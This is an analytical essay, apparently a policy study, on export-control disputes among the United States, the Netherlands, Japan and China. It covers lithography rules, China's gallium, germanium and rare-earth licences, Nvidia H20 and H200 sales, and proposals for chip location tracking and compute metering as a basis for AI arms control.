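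There is good evidence of American pressure. Before the deal, Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands could not blindly follow American demands, according to SCMP. DutchNews.nl reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to limits after pressure from the Biden administration. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, overstated the likeness when it described her March letter as an almost verbatim copy of Jake Sullivan's aims. Schreinemacher wanted to preserve a Dutch lead, which ASML holds over American toolmakers as well as Chinese ones.

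The Dutch and American governments were still arguing over export controls in 2026. In *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China credited the first Trump administration with getting The Hague to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and complained that the company planned to ship other advanced systems there by the end of the year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to a bill in Congress that he feared would turn the partnership into "cooperation by force", according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. Observers in Beijing could see from these disputes that Washington influenced Dutch policy but did not fully control it.

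### Beijing's answers to The Hague, Tokyo and Washington

Chinese officials never accepted that the allied rules were neutral. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 9, 2023*, Mao disapproved of the Dutch plan and said China had protested to The Hague. But she directed most of her answer at the United States, which she accused of coercing or courting other countries to adopt restrictions "against China".

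A reporter from the Dutch broadcaster NOS then asked about the goal of keeping a technological lead. Mao called it "understandable that countries want to preserve their technological and competitive edge", provided they did so through fair competition. She responded mildly to the kind of reason that had sounded like containment when Sullivan gave it. One answer at a press conference is weak evidence, but the same reason could reasonably alarm Beijing more when it came from Washington, because an American lead in computing is much more threatening to China than a Dutch lead in one kind of machine.

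Japan gave a purely military reason and got a harsher response. On 2 April China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his visiting Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, that Washington had once bullied Japan's chip industry and was now doing the same to China's. He also called Japan Washington's "minion", according to DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023). Hayashi repeated that the restrictions were not aimed at any specific country. In May China's commerce ministry told Tokyo to correct its "wrongdoings", according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to correct restrictions on chip exports, uphold free trade* (2023).

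| | The Hague | Tokyo | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the rule | None | None | China |
| Tone of Chinese officials in public | Disapproval, then an appeal to respect contracts | "Minion", "wrongdoings" | "Technological bullying", "hegemony" |
| Chinese measures over chips, 2022–2023 | None against the Netherlands alone | None against Japan alone; complaint raised at the WTO | Formal WTO case; restrictions on Micron |
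| High-level contact soon afterwards | Vice President Han Zheng visits in May 2023 | Foreign minister visits Beijing in April 2023, the first such visit in over three years | Xi meets Biden five weeks after the rule |

The Dutch and Japanese ministers used nearly the same wording, so the wording cannot explain why Beijing was ruder to Tokyo. Territorial disputes, Taiwan and the memory of the Second World War are better explanations. Neutral wording might explain why China took no trade measure against either ally alone, but so might the fact that Washington had acted first, with a much broader rule. China also had a practical reason to go easy on the allies. OSW attributes the mild treatment of The Hague to Chinese chipmakers' need for Dutch machines to make less advanced chips. China's imports of Dutch equipment rose 64.8 percent in the first seven months of 2023 as its companies rushed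 to buy before the rule took effect.

Later disputes also suggest that dependence mattered more than wording. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The government again said it was protecting its own security and supply, but this time others depended on goods from China. Within days of the takeover, Beijing blocked the company's exports from its Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned of shortages.

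Japan had feared a similar response for some time. Fortune (2024) reported that Toyota had privately warned officials in Tokyo that Beijing might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its equipment controls. By February 2026, amid a quarrel over Taiwan, China no longer used neutral language with Japan. MOFCOM added Japanese companies to its control list to curb Japan's "remilitarization", and put another 20, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods. The watch list closely resembles the American Unverified List.

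Neutral wording did make it easier for China and the Netherlands to keep talking. In March 2024 another Dutch trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, that Dutch controls "do not target any country". Wang asked the Netherlands to let companies honour their contracts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Tells Netherlands to Continue Servicing Chip Tools, Pushes Back on Controls* (2024). Wang could discuss the servicing of lithography machines with van Leeuwen without believing him. China could blame the United States and keep dealing with the Netherlands, much as the Soviet Union had blamed Congress in the 1970s.

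### China's licences for gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023, the first working day after the Dutch rule appeared, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence starting 1 August. China produces about 80 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its germanium. Manufacturers use them in chips, fibre optics and solar panels, and in military radar and night-vision equipment.

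China's explanation was much like Nishimura's. At a briefing, the commerce ministry's spokeswoman, Shu Jueting, said the metals had both military and civilian uses, and that requiring licences would protect national security and help China meet its non-proliferation obligations (MOFCOM, 2023). The measure "does not target any specific country", she said, and "export control does not prohibit exports". She added that China had notified the American and European governments in advance through their regular export-control dialogues. Later in the briefing she accused Washington of abusing export controls on chips.

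European officials did not believe China's explanation. *China restricts exports of two metals* (Liboreiro, 2023) quotes a European Commission spokesperson who feared that the restrictions were "unrelated to the need to protect the global peace" or to China's non-proliferation duties. Mao denied that China was retaliating and called its controls "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory". Schreinemacher, by contrast, had spent months explaining the Dutch rule to the Commission and seeking its support.

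Within two days, a former Chinese vice-minister of commerce, Wei Jianguo, undermined the official account. He said the controls were only a beginning and that China had more countermeasures if Washington tightened its own rules (Ma, 2023, *Former vice-minister of commerce*). He also called the controls a "well thought-out heavy punch" (Taipei Times, 2023). Wei no longer spoke for the government and may have exaggerated. But a state newspaper published the interview, and a government that wanted only to keep gallium out of foreign radars would have had good reason to discourage it.

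Chinese customs data showed no exports of unwrought gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, although China's licensing rule named no country and China was still selling to others. American buyers could obtain some supplies through third countries, and some may not have applied for licences. Still, a neutral licensing system had produced a near-ban on exports to the United States before Beijing announced an actual ban.

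### The ban on sales to the United States

MOFCOM stopped using neutral wording on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The notice it issued that day named the United States in its title, according to CSET's translation. One clause banned exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Another said that China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and would check the end use of graphite more strictly.

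The official reason was still national security and non-proliferation, but MOFCOM's spokesperson also accused Washington of politicising and weaponising trade. This resembles the American pattern of 2022, when officials focused on weapons in the text of the rule but on competition in their speeches. The clause on military users fits the stated reason closely. The ban on sales to every American buyer fits it only if Beijing thinks that civilian and military buyers in the United States are too hard to tell apart, which is the argument Washington has made about China.

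### Rare earths and the October 2025 rules

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them, which are used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. MOFCOM again cited national security and non-proliferation and said the controls targeted no particular country. In *Commission must tackle China's export restrictions on rare earth elements*, members of the European Parliament described the licences as a response to the tariffs.

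An export control that names no target can spread harm more widely than one that does. When China began requiring licences for magnet exports, European and Japanese carmakers ran short because they had to apply just as American firms did, even though China was responding to American tariffs. The Dutch rule did not cause such widespread harm, because only a few factories in the world need immersion lithography machines. Dutch officials expected about 20 licence applications a year.

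On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, China greatly expanded its own. It added five more rare earths and required licences for some goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology. It also restricted industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Under the new rules, officials would generally refuse licences to foreign military users and review sales for making advanced chips case by case. MOFCOM justified the rules by saying that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, harming China's security.

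American officials saw the Chinese rules as economic coercion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared them to a bazooka aimed at the free world's supply chains, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called them a power grab. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. MOFCOM replied that the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one only about 900. *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, by the technology analyst Triolo, describes the Chinese system as a mirror image of the American one, including its reach over foreign-made goods. Triolo argues that American controls forced Beijing to take its own controls seriously. That is plausible, though China's Export Control Law dates from 2020, two years before the main American chip controls.

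### The truce and where the controls stand

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. For a year, China suspended the October rules and the general part of its 2024 ban, and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates. Washington also reduced some tariffs. On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause on the October rules was due to lapse, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027 "in a short statement" that gave no further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of the 2024 ban to 27 January.

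| Chinese control | Event shortly before | Country named | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Dutch rule on equipment | None | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users, December 2024 | US rule on memory and equipment | United States | In force |
| General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | Same US rule | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
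| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets, April 2025 | US tariffs | None | In force |
| More rare earths and foreign-made goods, October 2025 | US rule on affiliates | None | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

*China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports that the April licences still cover dysprosium and terbium, which are required for the strongest magnets. Beijing can therefore slow deliveries to an American arms maker or a German carmaker without announcing anything, even while the truce is in force.

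The November extensions also came in the same month as new American restrictions. The rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, and MOFCOM could have responded by letting the ban on sales to the United States return nine days later. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing evidently valued the wider trade talks more than an immediate response, but extending the suspension for two months meant the ban could soon return.

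### Whether the disbelief is symmetrical

Each side treats the other's security justification as a pretext, often on similar evidence. Both can point to suspicious timing, rules that burden civilian buyers, and current or former officials who described a broader aim. A government would say that its rule targeted no country whether or not it was sincere, so the phrase, like the denials in the earlier calculation, should hardly change anyone's belief.

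The timing is stronger evidence against China's claim to target no country than against the Dutch and Japanese claims, though it is weaker than it first appears. Most of China's mineral controls followed a Western measure within days, too soon for officials to have drafted them in response, so they probably had the rules ready to use. But the United States and its allies imposed restrictions so often after 2022 that a Chinese control announced at a random time would often have closely followed one. China's antimony licensing, which Global Trade Alert dates to 15 August 2024, had no equally obvious trigger.

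Chinese officials tend to attribute Dutch and Japanese controls to American coercion, which leaves them free to court the Dutch and sometimes the Japanese government. European and American officials attribute China's controls to its own strategy, because there is no outside power to blame. Officially targeting no country therefore helps a small ally more than a large rival. The ally can present itself as a reluctant participant, and the evidence of American pressure makes that believable.

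Neutral wording did not reliably make restrictions easier to withdraw. China suspended both its 2024 ban, which named the United States, and a set of rules that named no country, because both were part of the same bargain. It kept the neutral licensing requirements of 2023 and April 2025. Naming the target may have made the 2024 ban easier to relax, since MOFCOM could do so for American buyers alone by suspending a single clause. Officials can relax a neutral rule without a public retreat by approving more licences, but outsiders cannot easily see this, so it does little to reassure a suspicious rival.

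China's handling of its 2024 notice is more informative than the wording of any of these rules. In the truce, it traded away the ban on civilian buyers and kept the ban on military ones. A government sincerely worried about military use would do that, but so would one that valued the civilian ban mainly as something to bargain with. Either way, the ban it kept is the one that fits the stated reason.

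## Permission to sell Nvidia chips to China, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 Washington allowed the sale of some advanced AI chips to China, which was part of what China's commerce ministry had been asking for. U.S. officials justified this mostly on commercial grounds, citing jobs, market share, revenue for the Treasury, and the hope of keeping Chinese programmers tied to American products. Chinese officials nonetheless discouraged companies from buying the chips, which suggests that losing access to them was not Beijing's main objection to the controls. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

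### The worldwide rule and its repeal

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before it left office. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the framework sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. In the large middle group, a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country in that group could receive about 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. The Carnegie analysts thought the framework's designers were trying to balance controlling powerful AI, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over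 governments that had not taken a side.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Neither complaint was about malicious actors, the framework's official concern. But Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to keep withholding the technology from adversaries.

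The repeal did not loosen restrictions on China, because the framework had only continued an existing ban on sales there. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export law. MOFCOM threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning. Beijing thus saw Washington loosen its rules for other countries on commercial grounds while trying to keep a Chinese competitor out of their markets, a combination that is hard to explain as a precaution against Chinese weapons.

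The Carnegie analysts had warned that an administration using chips as leverage might give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, such as extra purchases of American soybeans. They were thinking mainly of the middle group of countries, but within ten weeks Washington was using chips to bargain with China itself.

### The H20 as a security risk and a bargaining chip

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the thresholds that BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the H20 might be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". This was close to the military reason BIS gave in 2022, when it cited supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions. Nvidia warned that it could lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

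In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, though the H20 had not changed in the previous three months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "a negotiating chip" that Washington had used in trade talks in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to the deal on rare-earth magnets. Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best product, and that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

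The bargaining explanation undermined the April claim the most, because an official who seriously feared that the H20 would help design warheads would be reluctant to trade it for magnets. The trade can reasonably be defended on the grounds that governments routinely weigh one risk against another and American missiles need those magnets, but this defense implies that the danger from the H20 was modest enough to accept in exchange for them.

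In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. He also called the H20 chip obsolete. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in approving sales whose risks it was responsible for judging.

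### The H200 and the January 2026 conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he had told Xi Jinping he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must be tested in an American laboratory. Because this brings them into the United States, Washington can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff and avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

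BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. It capped shipments to China and required sellers to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers needed. Sellers also had to identify the chips' users, restrict resale, and disclose anyone who would use the chips remotely.

These conditions were the closest Washington had come to offering chips in return for proof of civilian use. Tang and Tran doubt that officials could enforce them, since buyers can move chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They also think such checks raise counterintelligence fears in the buying country and so push it towards its own chips. Beijing could therefore see a condition meant to show that Washington cared only about military use as a way to map Chinese data centres.

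The relaxation is also evidence about which of the 2022 reasons was the main one. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance that triggered the original ban. It remains just as useful for simulating an explosion after Nvidia releases a better chip, so a government worried about weapons laboratories would have little reason to release it because it is old. Its age would matter more to a government trying to preserve a lead, which depends on the gap between the chips on each side. Tang and Tran note that American data centres were retiring their H200s by early 2026. Selling them to China fits Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead better than it fits the aim stated in the October 2022 rule, provided officials accept a somewhat smaller lead.

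### Beijing's limits on buying

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 soon after the US reversal. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September the antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. The Financial Times reported the same week that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

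Customs officers stepped up checks on Nvidia chips that autumn. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese processors. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October, and Colette Kress, its finance chief, said that large orders had never arrived.

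Beijing treated the H200 less harshly. Tang and Tran describe reports that officials approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models. Beijing wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model for its users, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

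In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed. Five days later, Trump hosted Xi at a state dinner in Washington that Huang was expected to attend. Beijing evidently did not think it needed to release the chips to secure the visit.

Chinese officials said little in public about the sales. When Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced in November that shipments had stopped, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied only that China had already explained its position of principle many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). State media said more. In March, Global Times had published an analyst's view that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China.

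### How many chips moved

The US government approved the export of far more chips than China took. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. They cover the H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X.

| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD ask to sell | More than 3.4 million | To 11 May 2026 |
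| BIS approves | 879,868 | To 11 May 2026 |
| Beijing reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales to China under licence | $2.4 billion, perhaps 80,000 chips | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

The last figure comes from Kress. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company had no plans for further shipments, but she gave no reason. The estimate of 80,000 chips assumes a price of about $30,000 each, a little less than a card cost as part of a Chinese server a year earlier. On that assumption, Nvidia sold China less than a tenth of the chips BIS had approved, and most of those sales came late. In July Kessler had told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping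 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

If Nvidia had sold the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong during that quarter, it would have received about $4,000 for each, which is implausibly low. Either most were still unsold, or the two anonymous people who gave Reuters the figure were wrong. The evidence of a shortage inside China is firmer. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year before. Chinese internet companies wanted the chips badly, but several had obtained only about 10,000 each.

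As an alternative, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, but they may not all be delivered. Beijing had stopped companies from buying a similar card the year before.

### The argument in Washington

Critics of the sales, who had wanted to hold back Chinese AI laboratories by denying them computing power, objected most to the number of chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

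The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) accuses BIS of approving sales to companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, and Nvidia of proposing to work through possible smuggling fronts. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists the main approvals as 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list, account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

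The Pentagon's designation does not by itself forbid sales of American goods, and it can apply to companies whose links to the military have little to do with weapons. It still weakens the military reason for the restrictions, because one American department says that Alibaba works with the Chinese armed forces while another cleared it to receive 75,000 of the chips that Washington had once withheld to keep them from those forces. Reports in November that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought several H200s added to the critics' case. Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry said she was not aware of the details and objected to American "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

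Defenders of the sales argued that selling older chips was safer than a ban. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thought a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the money to compete abroad. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A BIS spokesperson said the January rule had added significant security requirements, and Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and authorised.

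The critics feared that China would receive large numbers of chips, but Chinese customs held most of them back. The defenders expected the sales to keep China dependent on American chips, but the Chinese government can prevent that by controlling what its companies import. Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that the policy did not seem to alter China's push for its own chips, and the trade figures since then support their conclusion.

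Trump's officials disagreed in public about what the policy was. On 13 November 2026, Bessent complained about delays in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Chinese firms had used to reach Nvidia chips through rented computing. He said that Trump had made clear China should not receive "any Nvidia chips above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, so whether such an instruction covered it depends on which of these is measured. A week later, after Washington had restricted this kind of rented computing, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Lutnick has since agreed to testify before Congress, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress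 on Nvidia* (2026).

### Why the sales did not reassure Beijing

One explanation is that Beijing believed the sales were meant to get China addicted to American technology, as Lutnick had said on television. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found his remark insulting, and that it helped prompt regulators to discourage purchases of the H20. Of all these cases, this comes closest to direct evidence that a stated reason changed a rival's behaviour. However, the sources were anonymous, and the insult would have been a convenient explanation for officials who wanted to protect Huawei. The regulator had also summoned Nvidia about the H20's security, and Beijing might have acted on that alone. Beijing also restricted the far better chip that Trump offered in December, although his announcement didn't mention addiction.

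The illustrative arithmetic used earlier shows how a remark like Lutnick's could cancel a concession. Suppose Beijing is 80 percent sure that Washington wants containment. Suppose also that a government with limited aims would have a 70 percent chance of approving the sales, and that one seeking containment would have a 50 percent chance, since it might hope to keep China dependent. The approval lowers Beijing's belief to 74 percent. If a containing government would then have a 60 percent chance of making Lutnick's remark and a limited one a 30 percent chance, the remark raises the belief to 85 percent, higher than before the offer. Lutnick was talking mainly to Americans who thought the sales too generous, and the argument most likely to persuade them was that the sales would hurt China.

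The details of the Chinese limits fit well with a fear of dependence, whether or not Lutnick contributed to that fear. Companies train new models occasionally but run them for customers constantly, so inference is the steadier market and the one where reliance on a supplier would be hardest to undo. By letting in a few H200s for training and reserving inference for Chinese processors, Beijing got the help it most needed with little risk of lasting dependence.

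Washington could also withdraw the permission at any time, having allowed, blocked and again allowed the H20 within about three months. A licence creates no obligations beyond its own terms. After Mast's disclosure, Beijing could also see that a congressional committee chairman from the president's own party was working against the sales. This is the problem of spoilers that Pauly describes, and Trump did nothing to show that he could control them.

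A buyer who expects to lose access has good reason to buy quickly. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy Dutch lithography machines, and Chinese internet companies tried to do the same with Nvidia's H200 until their own government stopped them. The risk of a new ban explains why Beijing kept paying for a domestic chip industry, but not why it turned away chips that would have kept working for years after any ban. Industrial policy probably explains why Beijing treated the machines and the chips differently, since lithography machines help Chinese factories make chips, while Nvidia processors compete with the chips those factories make.

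That points to the remaining explanation, that Beijing wanted domestic chips whatever Washington did. Sacks came to this view in December 2025, when he said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Beijing's policy was older than the controls. Between April 2025 and January 2026, officials in Washington variously cited supercomputers, rare-earth magnets, addiction to American technology, jobs and technological superiority. Beijing's advice to its companies hardly changed over that period, except that it was more permissive about the H200, the chip that Chinese factories were least able to match.

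Beijing seems to have preferred Chinese chips but still wanted American ones as a stopgap. It admitted some H200s when its companies ran short, and it protested and threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted rented computing in November 2026. Its preference for Chinese chips also cannot be cleanly separated from earlier American actions, since the near-collapse of ZTE in 2018 had already taught Chinese officials the risks of dependence.

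On any of these explanations, chips gave the United States less leverage in negotiation than many American officials assumed. Stan reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and that the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. By then BIS had approved more than four times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly prepared to let in.

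## Chip tracking and proposals to build arms control on hardware

Nvidia's chips provided little leverage in negotiations in 2025 and 2026, but many proposals for limiting advanced AI by agreement still depend on chips. A device that reports where a chip is, or how much computing it has done, could help Washington keep chips out of China and help each government check whether the other is keeping its promises. In a dispute with Nvidia in July 2025, Chinese officials treated such tracking as a threat.

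### Why the proposals rest on chips

Governments can limit something by agreement only if they can find it, count it and withhold it from others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that compute meets these conditions better than data, algorithms or trained models do. A large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can withhold chips, and the number of operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the model can do.

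The small number of suppliers also makes AI chips easier to track. If Nvidia, AMD and Huawei fitted a reporting device to every new chip they made, most of the world's new AI chips would carry one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons and want governments to know where the high-end ones are. But tracking chips is harder than tracking weapons-grade uranium, which has very few civilian buyers, because companies own millions of AI chips and use most of them for ordinary business.

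Limits on hardware may also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build extremely capable AI on widely available machines. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which made competitive models partly through better memory management and synthetic data. Any agreed limit on compute would therefore need regular revision.

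### How a chip could report where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress against smuggling, has brought the most attention to location checks. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three main methods. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site and count the chips, or an American company that keeps secure control of the chips could certify that none are missing. The third method, a ping, works remotely:

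1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip combines that number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back an answer that only that key could produce.
3. The server measures how long the answer took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

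A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. Its owner can delay the response but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer.

A quick response is good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one is ambiguous, because a congested network can cause the same delay as a smuggled chip. A chip kept offline does not respond at all. A well-equipped laboratory might also extract the chip's key and install it in a machine near the server while the chip is used elsewhere.

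Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses a version of this method. It estimates the location of more than 100,000 data-centre chips from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had told Congress in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

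Location checks cannot identify who is using a chip. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every check, which is why the November 2026 rule on rented computing depends on knowing the customer.

### How compute reporting would work

An agreement to limit the training of powerful models would need to measure computing as well as locate chips. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, 10,000 of them, roughly what several Chinese internet companies had reportedly obtained by late 2026, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, they would need about a month. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they had run could use this calculation to check a declared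 amount of computing.

The hard part is getting truthful data. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and could report these figures now. But these records do not cover privately owned data centres, and a customer can split a training run among several providers.

Software can also infer what a cluster is doing from its power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against users trying to hide their training runs. Even without deception, false alarms could cause disputes between governments that already distrust each other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both training and other work. It would flag 95 real training runs and 495 other jobs, so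 about five out of six flags would be wrong.

On-chip metering would be more direct. In one design Ansari describes, small security circuits give the chip a usage allowance that shrinks as it computes and that only an authorised party can renew. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than one percent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Existing chips count operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software.

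Nobody has a working prototype of a chip meter suitable for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for metered chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, Chinese factories may make enough advanced chips that American and Taiwanese suppliers no longer matter much.

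Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. Location pings and customer checks are much closer to use, and they suit a government enforcing its own ban. Washington is therefore likely to build a one-sided system first, and Beijing would judge any later proposal for a shared system by its experience with the one-sided one.

### One device, two stated purposes

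Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Its sponsors justified it as a way to detect smuggling, improve compliance with export controls and protect American competitiveness. The bill would require location verification on advanced chips before export, and sellers would have to report chips that had moved, changed hands or shown signs of tampering. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

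In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The reported version would let the department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

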